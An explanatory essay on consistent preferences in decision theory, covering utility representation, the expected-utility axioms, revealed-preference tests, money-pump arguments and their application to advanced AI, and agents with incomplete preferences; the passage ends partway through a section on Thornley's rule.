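# Whether models of agents should assume consistent preferences

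## What consistent preferences are, and how real choices depart from them

Economists, decision theorists and AI researchers commonly describe an agent (such as a shopper, a firm or a computer program) by its preferences, meaning which option it ranks higher in each pair it might face. Most of their models assume that these rankings form one consistent order, which a single set of numbers can represent. The assumption keeps the mathematics simple, and many theorists also defend it as a standard of rationality. But people often make choices that fit no such order, and researchers have begun to find similar patterns in language models. Theorists have responded in four ways. Some hold that an agent ought to be consistent and that models should require it. Others would let an agent leave some options unranked. A third group accepts that human preferences conflict and tries to repair them into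 one ranking, while a fourth would stop treating preferences as the foundation. All four groups use a shared vocabulary that comes mostly from economics.

### From a ranking to a utility function

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to an agent, and comparative because it evaluates one thing relative to another, unlike a judgement that something is good. A preference relation is a collection of these comparisons. Given options X and Y, the agent may strictly prefer X (X ≻ Y), strictly prefer Y, or be indifferent, judging the two exactly equal (X ~ Y). The relation may also include no comparison of the two. The notation X ≽ Y means that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y.

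A preference relation is complete if it ranks every pair of options. It is transitive if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z imply X ≽ Z. Neither property implies the other. Someone who ranks tea over coffee and has no view about any other drink has transitive but incomplete preferences. If someone ranks tea over coffee, coffee over cocoa and cocoa over tea, their preferences are complete over those three drinks but not transitive.

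If preferences have both properties and the list of options is finite, a utility function is easy to build. The lowest-ranked option gets 0, the next gets 1, and so on, with equal numbers for ties. Then u(X) > u(Y) exactly when X ≻ Y. Any other numbers in the same order work equally well, so 0, 1, 2 and 0, 1, 1000 describe the same agent, and the size of the gaps means nothing. Infinite sets of options need a further condition. For example, a shopper might compare bundles by the amount of bread and look at the wine only to break ties. If both goods come in continuous quantities, this ranking is complete and transitive, but no assignment of real numbers reproduces it. The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that adding a continuity condition guarantees that a utility function exists.

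Economists once thought of utility as a quantity of pleasure and derived preferences from it. At the start of the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure such a quantity and that economists should make do with rankings. Economists have since derived utility from preferences instead, without reference to pleasure, so an agent that "maximises utility" may be completely selfless or joyless.

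### The expected-utility axioms

A ranking of outcomes does not determine how an agent will choose when outcomes are uncertain. An agent that prefers A to B and B to C might or might not take B for certain over a coin flip between A and C. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern solved this problem in the 1940s by starting from preferences over gambles. Demski, on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, defines a gamble recursively as either a plain outcome or a probability distribution over finitely many gambles. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem requires four axioms.

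- Completeness: for any gambles A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between B and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: A ≽ B if and only if, for any gamble C and any probability p above zero, the agent ranks "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as high as "B with probability p, otherwise C".

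Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the agent always ranks gambles by their expected utility, the average of u weighted by the probabilities.

In outline, the proof is as follows. Let A be the best outcome and C the worst, with u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. By continuity, every other outcome X has some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between X for certain and a gamble that yields A with probability p and C otherwise. Let u(X) = p. By independence, replacing each outcome in a larger gamble with its equivalent gamble over A and C doesn't change the agent's ranking. Only A and C then remain as prizes, and the total chance of A is the expected utility of the original gamble. An agent that prefers A to C prefers the higher chance of A, so it ranks gambles by expected utility.

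Suppose u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, and the agent is indifferent between B for certain and a 70% chance of A with C otherwise. Then u(B) = 0.7. A coin flip between A and B has expected utility 0.85, so the agent must prefer the coin flip to an 80% chance of A with C otherwise. We can infer this preference without asking about it. The utilities also represent more than the order of the outcomes, because multiplying u by a positive constant or adding a constant to it leaves the ratio of the gaps (here 3 to 7) unchanged. Those gaps measure the agent's willingness to trade one risk for another, which need not match how intensely the agent feels its desires.

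Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities to be objective chances. Other expected-utility theorists, including Leonard Savage, took them to be the agent's own degrees of belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* allows for both readings. On either reading, the theorem shows only that an agent satisfies the axioms if and only if its preferences can be represented as maximizing expected utility. Why an agent should satisfy the axioms requires a separate argument. The best-known one is the money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent with inconsistent preferences worse off by its own ranking.

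*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin et al., 2025), a study of the preferences of language models, calls preferences "coherent" when they are complete and transitive. Here, preferences are "consistent" when they are complete and transitive and, where risk is involved, also satisfy continuity and independence.

### Reading preferences off purchases

Economists can observe behaviour but can rarely inspect preferences directly. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preference by choice, without reference to mental states. If a consumer buys bundle x when bundle y costs no more, the consumer reveals a preference for x over y. Under his weak axiom of revealed preference, the same consumer cannot elsewhere reveal a preference for y over x. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) recounts that Hendrik Houthakker extended this rule in 1950 from pairs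 of bundles to cycles of any length. Both men assumed that the observer knows what the consumer would buy at every possible price. Sydney Afriat dropped that assumption in 1967 and worked from a finite list of purchases, which is the form real data always take.

The condition he arrived at is now called the generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, a name Hal Varian gave it in 1982. At purchase t, the consumer buys bundle xᵗ at prices pᵗ. This reveals a preference for xᵗ over any bundle y that cost no more at those prices, and a strict preference if y cost less. A list of purchases satisfies GARP if it contains no chain of bundles in which the consumer reveals a preference for each bundle over the next and a strict preference for the last over the first.

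Two purchases can be enough to violate consistency. At prices (1, 2), a buyer picks 2 units of the first good and 4 of the second, spending 2 + 8 = 10. At prices (2, 1), the buyer picks 4 units of the first and 2 of the second, again spending 10. Each time, the other bundle would have cost 8. The first purchase therefore reveals a strict preference for (2, 4) over (4, 2), and the second reveals the reverse.

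Afriat's theorem makes this test exact. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, give it as an equivalence: a list of purchases satisfies GARP if and only if some continuous, concave, strictly increasing utility function makes every purchase the best affordable one. Both conditions hold exactly when one can find a utility level uᵗ and a positive weight λᵗ for each purchase such that, for every pair of purchases s and t,

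uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ),

where pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ) is the difference in cost between the two bundles at prices pᵗ. In the example that difference is −2 both ways, so the inequalities become u² ≤ u¹ − 2λ¹ and u¹ ≤ u² − 2λ². Adding them gives 0 ≤ −2(λ¹ + λ²), which is impossible for positive weights. When the inequalities do have a solution, the solution supplies the utility function directly, and a computer can look for one by linear programming.

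The theorem assumes that close to any bundle there is another that the consumer likes better. Without this assumption the test would have no content, because a consumer who is indifferent between all bundles could have made any set of purchases. A GARP test therefore checks consistency and this mild assumption together.

The test is also pass or fail, so a buyer whose choices are inconsistent by only a penny fails. Afriat therefore proposed an efficiency index. A preference counts as revealed only when the rejected bundle cost no more than e times the money spent, and the index is the largest e, up to 1, at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, both rejected bundles cost 8 when the buyer spent 10. At any e above 0.8, both cost strictly less than e times the money spent, so the contradiction remains. At 0.8 they cost exactly that amount and the contradiction disappears, so the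 index is 0.8. One can read 1 − e, here 20%, as the share of the budget that the buyer wastes.

Real buyers can do better than that. Varian (1990), in *Goodness-of-Fit for Revealed Preference Tests*, reanalysed an experiment with 38 long-term patients at Central Islip State Hospital, who earned tokens as part of their treatment and spent them on goods such as cigarettes, candy and milk. Over seven weeks the experimenters doubled and halved the prices of groups of goods. Nine patients violated GARP. The least consistent of them scored 0.81 on Afriat's index and the next 0.91, and Varian concluded that the behaviour was very close to utility maximisation. He also noted that one number for a whole data set gives little sign of which purchases caused the violations, so he built a separate measure for each purchase.

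A high score means little if the buyer could not have failed at the prices offered. When prices stay fixed and only the budget changes, a buyer who always spends the whole budget cannot violate GARP. The fourfold price swings in the hospital make those results more informative than a pass at steady prices would be, but they cover only a few dozen people and a short list of everyday goods.

### When the same question gets different answers

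Afriat's index treats inconsistency as waste. Psychologists had already found another way to handle it, as noise. In 1927 L. L. Thurstone modelled each option as having a value that fluctuates from one judgement to the next around a fixed average. The agent picks whichever option has the higher value at that moment. If the fluctuations are independent and normally distributed, with averages μ and standard deviations σ, the chance of choosing x over y is

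P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Mazeika and colleagues fit this version to the answers of language models. The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic one and gives each option a single score s:

P(x ≻ y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sₓ − sᵧ)).

Both are random utility models. With these models, an observer can still assign a utility function to an agent whose choices contradict each other, provided the contradictions behave like noise.

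That proviso can be tested. In the Bradley-Terry model the odds multiply, so an agent that picks A over B 70% of the time (odds of 7 to 3) and B over C 80% of the time (4 to 1) must pick A over C about 90% of the time (28 to 3). Strong stochastic transitivity is a weaker requirement. It says that if the agent picks A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the example, that means at least 80% of the time. If the agent picked A over C only 75% of the time, no set of Bradley-Terry scores could produce all three rates.

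Thurstone's model imposes strong stochastic transitivity only if all options fluctuate equally. Let A, B and C have averages 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5 for A and B and 3 for C. The formula then gives 92% for A over B, 63% for B over C and 74% for A over C, which is below the 92% that strong stochastic transitivity requires. The model still satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, which here requires only that A beat C at least half the time. The version that Mazeika and colleagues use, with a separate σ for each option, can therefore fit choice patterns that Bradley-Terry cannot.

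### Five kinds of departure

"Inconsistent" covers several things that have different causes and call for different remedies.

| Departure | Example | What fails |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle | A collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. | Transitivity |
| Unranked pair | Someone cannot say whether losing the pyramids of Giza or losing the giant panda would be worse, and does not think them equally bad. | Completeness |
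| Random variation | A diner who faces the same two soups on ten days takes the tomato on seven of them. | One fixed answer per pair |
| Framing effect | A patient accepts an operation that "90% survive" and declines it when the doctor says that "10% die". | Preference for the option itself, whatever its wording |
| Reversal over time | Someone prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but takes the $100 when day 30 arrives. | One ranking across dates |

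Preferences can fail to be transitive even when each judgement is sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a thousand cups of coffee, each with one grain of sugar more than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker who likes coffee unsweetened is indifferent between each cup and the next but prefers the first to the last, which means that her indifference is not transitive. Differences too small to notice can also produce a full cycle of strict preferences. In an example from the philosopher George Schumm, a shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, because in each comparison the other two colours look equally attractive to her.

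A person may lack a ranking of two options for different reasons. Sometimes they have only failed to reflect or gather facts, and could find a definite ranking if they did. In other cases, several rankings would fit what they care about equally well, or there is no common measure for the considerations on each side. An observer who sees only choices will have trouble detecting a missing ranking or the reason for it, because a person who is forced to choose will pick an option anyway. Mazeika and colleagues, for instance, force a choice by instructing the language model to answer only "A" or "B".

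The five departures are easy to confuse in a data set. Suppose someone chooses A over B, then B over C, then C over A. That may be a real cycle, one random slip, three forced answers about unranked options, or a change of mind halfway. Repeating the choices helps distinguish some of these. If the person picks C over A on 80% of later trials and also keeps to the other two answers, independent noise around fixed scores is no longer a credible explanation. Averaging can also hide a departure. If an agent always takes the first-listed option and the researcher swaps the order on half the trials, the agent will choose each option 50% of the time, as if it were indifferent.

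Similarly, a preference that reverses over time is not necessarily inconsistent. A person who wants food before lunch but not afterwards is responding to changed circumstances, and new information or a change of taste can also shift a ranking without contradiction. The $100 case is different because the person learns nothing new by waiting.

A harder problem is deciding what counts as the same option. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a dinner guest named Erna takes an apple when the bowl also holds an orange but declines the apple when it is the last piece of fruit. She seems to have reversed her choice between an apple and nothing because of an orange she did not want. The inconsistency disappears if the options are described as "taking an apple" and "taking the last apple", and most people would say that this description is the right one. But a theorist who may redescribe options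 without limit can explain away any pattern of choices, including every row of the table. To call choices inconsistent, one must therefore first judge which differences between two situations an agent may reasonably care about. Good manners are plainly a reasonable concern, though most people would say that the wording of a survival statistic is not.

### Predicting, finding out, designing

Whether consistency is a good assumption depends on what the model is for. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) contrasts economists, who mostly try to recover an agent's objectives from data, with engineers, who usually take the objective as given and compute the behaviour that best achieves it. Economists may want to predict what an agent will do or to find out what it wants, and a model can serve one of these aims without serving the other. Engineers have a third use for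 models, which is designing an agent.

The buyer with the index of 0.8 shows how they diverge. On both occasions, this buyer spent 8 of the 10 on whichever good was more expensive. Someone who only wants to predict the next purchase could use that rule and ignore utility. For prediction, consistency is an approximation that should be judged by its errors. It is close enough for Varian's hospital patients but poor for this buyer. Many economists likewise treat preferences as summaries of choice patterns and make no claim about what goes on in the mind.

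The spending rule cannot show what the buyer wants. Perhaps the buyer takes a high price as a sign of quality, in which case the error lies in a belief and the underlying wants may be perfectly consistent. Perhaps one of the purchases was a slip, or the buyer has no settled ranking of the two bundles. The purchases fit all of these explanations, but each implies a different answer about what would be good for the buyer. An analyst who assumes consistency and reads the purchases as noisy signs of one utility function has chosen among the explanations without evidence. Even perfectly consistent choices would be an imperfect guide to a person's own welfare, because people also choose out of concern for others, a sense of justice or commitment to a tradition. The Stanford Encyclopedia concludes that one cannot tie preference closely to both choice and a person's own welfare. Some philosophers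 turn instead to the preferences a person would have with full information and a calm mind, but those are hard to work out.

The case for consistency is most direct for someone designing an agent, because the designer doesn't have to match any existing preferences. Suppose a shopping program follows the buyer's rule. If it ranks (4, 2) at least as high as (2, 4), it overpaid the first time, when it spent 10 on a bundle it ranked no higher than one costing 8. If it ranks (2, 4) higher, it overpaid the second time. A programmer who notices this will want to fix it, however people behave in shops. A designer can also leave some pairs unranked on purpose. The example doesn't count against that, because the buyer's problem came from two contradictory rankings, not from a missing one.

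## The case for requiring consistency: inconsistent agents can be made to lose

Two contradictory rankings made the shopping program overpay. Defenders of consistency think that any agent whose preferences break the expected-utility axioms will similarly pursue a dominated strategy in some situation. A dominated strategy leaves the agent worse off, by its own ranking, than another strategy it could have chosen. The usual demonstration is a money pump, the simplest of which uses a cycle of preferences.

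### The cyclic money pump

Suppose an agent ranks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and will pay $1 to swap any option for one it ranks higher. It starts with A. A trader offers it C for A plus $1, then B for C plus $1, and finally A for B plus $1, and the agent accepts each time. It now holds A again but is $3 poorer than if it had refused all three offers. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an encyclopedia entry on AI, gives a version adapted from an argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro. Someone pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose and $50 to return to Berkeley, because at each stop they prefer the next city.

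The argument requires that the agent always prefer more money to less and keep the same preferences between trades. It doesn't require that any of the three options really be the best. An agent with any of the six strict rankings of A, B and C would have stopped trading before it paid to go in a circle.

An agent that knows all three offers are coming can escape this particular pump by working backwards from the last one. If it accepted B at the second offer, it would then accept A at the third and end up with A and 3 poorer. If it refused B, it would keep C and be only 1 poorer. It ranks C over A, so it refuses. It has then paid 1 for something it ranks above what it started with, which is no loss by its own ranking.

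A different series of offers makes this agent lose too. The agent again starts with A, and the trader announces three offers in advance. The first is to pay 1, keep A and end the trading. The second is to swap A for B and end the trading, and the third is to swap A for C. The agent knows that it would accept the third offer, so at the second it would be choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first offer, it is therefore choosing between paying 1 to keep A and ending up with B. It prefers A to B by more than 1, so it pays. But it could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer.

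The agent could avoid even this loss by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that plan, even though it would prefer C when the last offer comes. Philosophers call this resolute choice. Gustafsson (2022) defends the expected-utility axioms in *Money-Pump Arguments* and devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice. The dispute may matter more for software than for people, because a designer can write a program that keeps to its plans.

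### Losses from risk and from budgets

A cycle violates transitivity. Other arguments of this kind concern violations of independence, the axiom that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble leaves their order unchanged. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example adapted from the Allais paradox, a famous experiment. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). Most also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50% chance of $1 million (2A). No utility function fits both preferences. If $0 has utility 0, $1 million has utility 1 and $5 million has utility v, the first preference requires 0.9v < 1. The second requires 0.45v > 0.5, which means 0.9v > 1.

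An agent with these preferences can be made to lose money, because the second pair is a 50% chance of facing the first pair, and otherwise nothing. A switch, initially set to A, determines which gamble the agent will get, and a coin flip decides whether it plays at all. Before the flip, the agent faces 2A and 2B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the flip lets it play, it then faces 1A and 1B, so it pays another penny to move the switch back to A. It would have kept both pennies by leaving the switch alone.

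An inconsistent agent can also lose when nobody is trying to exploit it. Yudkowsky describes a hospital administrator, Robert, who wants only to save as many lives as he can with a fixed budget. Suppose he spends $1 million on a liver transplant that saves one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people. No single price per life fits both decisions. If he bought the machine instead of the transplant, he would save two more lives and have $900,000 left. Conversely, if Robert does save as many lives as possible, an observer can describe him as if he put a consistent price on a life. He might fund everything that costs less than $500,000 per life and nothing that costs more. This holds only roughly when some options are large compared with the budget. Robert needn't have a price in mind, and he may find the idea offensive.

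He may also value some lives more than others, for instance by counting one child as equal to five elderly patients. If these weights change from one decision to the next, he could rearrange his spending to save more people in one group without losing any in another.

### What a modeller gains

People who model agents have their own reasons to assume consistency, even if the agent never meets a money pump. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the standard definition of a rational agent in economics and computer science is one that acts as though it has beliefs and preferences and maximises expected utility, although real actors do this only approximately.

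Assuming consistent preferences makes a model simpler. For ten options, the modeller needs only one ranked list, rather than a separate preference for each of the 45 pairs.

That assumption is also easy to test. If we set ties aside, there are 2⁴⁵ ways to fill in the 45 preferences, or about 35 trillion. Only about 3.6 million of them match a single ranking, which is roughly one in ten million. An agent that answers at random will almost certainly fail the test, so a pass is strong evidence.

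Assuming consistent preferences also lets an adviser give definite advice. If an agent has a complete and transitive ranking, any finite list of options contains at least one that it ranks no lower than any other, and the adviser can recommend that one. If an agent instead prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then whichever of the three the adviser recommends, the agent prefers another. But the convenience of assuming consistency is not evidence that a given agent is consistent, and an adviser who wrongly assumes it will also give definite advice.

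### From money pumps to advanced AI

Some AI theorists have used these arguments to predict what advanced AI will be like. In its simplest form, the prediction takes three steps.

1. An agent whose choices fit no expected-utility function will pursue dominated strategies.
2. Advanced AI agents will avoid dominated strategies.
3. So the choices of advanced AI agents will fit an expected-utility function.

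For the first step, Yudkowsky relies on a family of results in which mathematicians start from many different conditions for not defeating one's own purposes and repeatedly arrive at probabilities and utilities. He thinks no rival framework has comparable support.

The second step depends on how people build AI systems. As Arbital explains, an agent that wastes $150 on taxis may notice the loss and change its own behaviour. Its programmers may notice first and change the agent for their own reasons. Training could have the same effect, because scoring behaviour by its results will tend to reinforce the less wasteful alternative. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning, the dominant way to train AI agents, already scores their actions with a numerical reward. None of these processes requires anyone to know or care about the axioms, only that particular losses get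 noticed and removed.

Yudkowsky's conclusion is more cautious than the third step. He accepts that perfect consistency takes too much computation for any real agent. For example, an agent might give a theorem a low probability when asked about it alone, but a higher probability to the theorem together with a lemma that helps to prove it. Two statements can't be more likely to both be true than one of them is alone, but the lemma made the agent think of the proof. He predicts that people won't be able to point in advance to a specific large inconsistency in an advanced agent. If an inconsistency is simple enough for people to foresee, the agent has enough computation to find it too, and if it does enough damage for people to care about, the agent has reason to remove it. On this view, systems should look more consistent to people as they become more capable, and researchers have begun to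 test this claim on language models.

He also lists ways the prediction could fail. An inconsistency might do no damage, so removing it wouldn't be worth even a little computation. Someone might build a powerful system by running a fixed algorithm on enormous computing power and prevent it from modifying itself. There might also be a better decision theory that nobody has found. He therefore advises against any safety plan that would fail catastrophically if advanced AI turned out not to be consistent in this sense.

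### Which axioms the pumps support

The first step needs a money pump for every axiom, but continuity lacks one. Gustafsson finds compelling arguments only for completeness, transitivity and independence. The philosopher Adam Bales, who examined the whole argument about AI in 2023, explains why continuity is different. An agent might prefer A to B and B to C, but never accept any risk of C, however small, for a chance of A. It would pay a penny to remove a 10% risk of C, and also to remove a risk of one in a trillion. This may be a strange way to spend money, but the agent gets something it wants each time, so it isn't guaranteed to lose. Bales suggests that an AI system might have such preferences by design, for instance if it treated the suffering of infinitely many people as infinitely bad.

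A modeller can respond by dropping continuity and using a weaker theory, which rules out less behaviour, or by openly keeping continuity as a simplification. Bales takes the second option seriously, and it seems reasonable for most practical purposes, but a modeller who chooses it can no longer claim that avoiding losses alone leads to expected utility.

Independence is also in dispute. According to *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Condition of Expected Utility Theory*, one argument for independence needs very few assumptions, but the versions strong enough for the standard derivation of expected utility need notably stronger assumptions. *On The Independence Axiom*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that an agent can drop the axiom without becoming exploitable. In the switch example, an agent that ranks whole plans can decide before the coin flip that it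 wants the switch at B, and then leave it there, so it pays one penny and gets the gamble it chose. This is resolute choice again, so anyone who thinks that agents can and should keep to such plans has little reason to worry that the agent will pay a second penny.

Defenders of the axioms have extended their arguments to new cases. Elga and Gustafsson (2026) argue in *Money Pumps for Agents Who Are Ambiguity Averse or Ambiguity Seeking* that, under very general conditions, an agent that treats unknown probabilities differently from known ones is open to a money pump. Elliott Thornley challenges completeness in *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, at least one of which is probably false.

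### Whether avoiding exploitation is worth the cost

Even if violating any of the axioms exposed an agent to a money pump, advanced AI might not avoid every pump. Bales argues that protection from money pumps is less useful than it seems. An exploitable preference does no harm until somebody exploits it, and that person must know about the preference, want to take advantage of it and have the right goods to trade. For example, if an agent has cyclic preferences over deposits of a rare mineral, only someone who controls some of the mineral can profit. Even perfectly consistent preferences don't protect an agent from fraudsters who lie, skilled investors who profit from knowing more than it does, or states that threaten force.

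Making an agent consistent also takes effort that its designers could use to improve, say, its financial reasoning. Being consistent takes computation too. An agent that chooses among 10 actions at each of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible courses of action to compare, and *Math for AI safety* calls the assumption of unbounded computing power a serious drawback of the classical picture. An agent can compute less by describing the world more coarsely or by approximating, but it then loses detail or accuracy.

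Bales's third cost arises when an AI system helps to design its successor. Suppose the system ranks A over B, B over C, and C over A, and it removes the cycle by making the successor rank A over C. The successor will then pay to exchange C for A. The original system ranks C over A, so by the original's preferences, the successor will pay for a worse outcome.

Bales also points to institutions that survive despite being exploitable. Imagine a company board on which Alice ranks Z over X over Y, Bob ranks X over Y over Z, and Carol ranks Y over Z over X. Each member's preferences are consistent, but by majority vote the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Many companies in competitive markets have boards that decide by majority vote, so either they lose little by being exploitable or voting has benefits that outweigh the losses. Bales calls this evidence suggestive, and it is probably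 no more than that. Boards rarely face a quick series of trades around a cycle, and companies have other reasons to let directors vote. But an AI agent might make thousands of trades a day with strangers, and an adversary with a copy of its code could spend as long as it liked searching for a cycle.

The hospital example also limits Bales's argument, because Robert loses lives even though nobody exploits him. Bales allows for this, but he thinks it justifies protection only against losses that are likely to arise naturally. He concludes that full immunity is probably not worth the sacrifices it would require. He allows the weaker claim that development will push AI systems towards approximate consistency, especially in situations they meet often and where exploitation is a serious risk. Modellers therefore have more reason to assume consistency in an agent's routine transactions than in its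 choices in unusual situations.

### The objection that utility maximisation is empty

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objects to the conclusion itself. He argues that even if advanced AI agents maximise expected utility, we can't predict anything about their behaviour from that fact, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Katja Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, illustrates the objection with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Utility can be defined over complete histories of the world, with a value of 1 for any history in which the creature always does exactly what it would in fact do in that situation, and 0 for all others. The creature then maximises utility by twitching.

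The same redescription works for the victim of the money pump. Perhaps it wanted to hold C, then B, then A, and thought the sequence was worth paying 3 for. Similarly, many people pay to fly to Paris and then pay to fly home, ending up where they started without being exploited. This is the most extreme form of the problem of redescribing options, which also came up with the dinner guest and the last apple. If a theorist may define utility over whole histories, the first step of the argument about AI applies to no agent, and its conclusion is true of anything, including a rock.

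The usual reply is that simple utility functions over outcomes are the ones that matter. A chess program that prefers winning to losing has a utility function one line long, which helps us predict how it will play in new positions. The twitching creature's utility function has to list every twitch, so it is as long as the behaviour it describes and predicts nothing new. Restricting utility to outcomes also restores the test. If utility depends only on what the agent finally holds and how much money it has, and more money is better, no utility function fits an agent that pays 3 to get back to A. Yudkowsky makes assumptions of this kind in his examples, where Robert wants to save lives and other agents want more fruit or more money.

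This reply rescues the argument, but the modeller then needs evidence from outside the axioms, which don't imply that an agent cares only about outcomes or that its utility function is simple. Bales suggests looking at how current training methods shape what systems pursue, or arguing that successful agents will tend to have simple goals. Neither approach has produced an established result. *Math for AI safety* says that a theory that could predict an agent's effective utility function from its training would be an important advance.

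Grace agrees that consistency doesn't strictly rule out any behaviour, but she thinks it can still make some behaviour more likely. Her argument depends on what happens inside the agent. She imagines an assistant program that agrees to buy its user a gym membership for $5 a week. It then upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, and finally takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a membership without morning classes, when one was on offer for $5. An observer could invent a utility function that fits these purchases. But if the program contains separate preferences for saving the user's money and for better memberships, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards. The program, its makers or its users will have a reason to change that.

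Grace also thinks such changes will usually be small. Suppose an agent sometimes treats a red ball as worth 10 blue balls and sometimes as worth 15. If it becomes consistent, it will more likely settle on a value of about 12 than develop a desire for an elaborate sequence of purchases. It will then waste less and pursue much the same things more effectively. Grace therefore expects pressure towards consistency to produce agents that pursue goals in the ordinary sense, although it could in principle produce a twitching creature.

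Nobody knows how strong the pressure is. Grace notes that it has not made humans consistent in hundreds of thousands of years, since people still make the inconsistent choices described in the Allais paradox. She adds that this is a weak guide to AI, because computers have quickly matched some abilities that took humans that long to develop. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that the arguments apply only to things with preferences that their own choices might thwart, so there may be no pressure on a system that lacks such preferences.

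An agent's owner can still put some pressure on it to change. Suppose an assistant consistently values red balls at $15 on Tuesdays and $10 on other days, so it has no internal conflict to resolve. But if its owner would never pay more than $12, the owner will want to change the assistant after the first Tuesday.

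## The case for leaving some options unranked

An agent with cyclic preferences loses money because its rankings contradict one another. An agent that leaves some pairs of options unranked may have no contradictory rankings, so anyone who wants it to rank every pair needs a different argument. Some philosophers and economists think such an agent can be perfectly reasonable, and some AI researchers want to build one. Critics argue that the agent will miss out on things it wants and will therefore fill in the missing rankings itself.

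### How an unranked pair differs from a tie

The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes a collector called Mira who loves marbles and matchsticks for different reasons. She would give up one matchstick for a hundred marbles. But if someone offers her four matchsticks for two of her marbles, she neither prefers the trade nor prefers to keep what she has. She still has no preference when the offer rises to five matchsticks, although she prefers five matchsticks to four. This means she didn't consider the original options exactly equal, because anything better than one of two equal options is also better than the other. Lederman thinks that many people compare careers or houses in the same way. Someone torn between a roomy house with a long commute and a cramped one near work may still be torn if the roomy house gains another square metre.

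The standard test is therefore to improve one option slightly. If that settles the choice, the two options were tied, and if it doesn't, they were unranked. A large enough improvement may still settle a choice between unranked options, as the hundred marbles do for Mira.

A single utility function cannot represent Mira's preferences. It would have to assign the same number to keeping her marbles, the four-matchstick trade and the five-matchstick trade, while also assigning a higher number to five matchsticks than to four. In 1962 the economist Robert Aumann dropped completeness from the expected-utility axioms and showed that there is still a utility function that gives X a higher number than Y whenever the agent prefers X. But that function also orders pairs that the agent leaves unranked, so nobody could use it to identify those pairs.

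Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in 2004 by using a set of utility functions. They proved that if an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy independence, transitivity and a form of continuity, there is a set U of utility functions such that

X ≽ Y if and only if the expected value of u(X) is at least that of u(Y) for every u in U.

The agent prefers X to Y if every function in the set gives X at least as high a value and at least one gives it a higher value. It is indifferent between them if every function gives them the same value, and it leaves them unranked if some functions give X a higher value and others give Y a higher value. An agent with complete preferences is the special case in which one function is enough.

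Truman Bewley applied the same idea to beliefs. His agent has one utility function but several probability distributions, and it prefers one option to another only if the first has higher expected utility under all of them. An investor who thinks a drug's chance of approval is between 20% and 60% would prefer buying shares in its maker to not buying them only if buying had higher expected utility at both ends of that range. Bewley added that an agent without a preference keeps what it already has.

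### An agent with two utility functions

Suppose an agent has two utility functions and faces three options, with these pairs of values:

- A+ = (4, 2)
- A = (3, 1)
- B = (1, 5)

Both functions give A+ a higher value than A, so the agent prefers A+ to A. The first function puts B below both A and A+, and the second puts it above both, so the agent doesn't rank B against either.

A weighted average of the two functions would force a ranking. B comes first if the first function gets less than half the weight, ranks below A+ but above A if it gets between half and two thirds, and comes last if it gets more. A+ beats A at every weight. An agent that leaves B unranked has, in effect, not settled on a weight.

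This agent can lose in two ways, depending on what it does when it has no preference. Suppose it accepts any swap that it doesn't rank as a change for the worse. It starts with A+, and a trader offers it B for A+ and then A for B. It accepts both swaps and ends up with A, having lost 1 on each utility function. Suppose instead that it refuses every unranked swap, as Bewley's agent does. It will never go from A+ to A. But if it starts with A and the trader offers B for A and then A+ for B, it refuses the first swap and keeps A, although accepting both would have given it A+.

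An agent with cyclic preferences wants to make each of the trades that ruin it. An agent that leaves B unranked against both A+ and A has no preference for or against swapping A+ for B, or B for A, so its preferences give it no reason to make the trades that would leave it with A instead of A+.

### Thornley's rule

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes a rule that keeps an agent from trading A+ for B and then B for A: never choose an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. Once the agent has swapped A+ for B, it has turned down A+, so it refuses the trader's offer of A, which is worse than A+.

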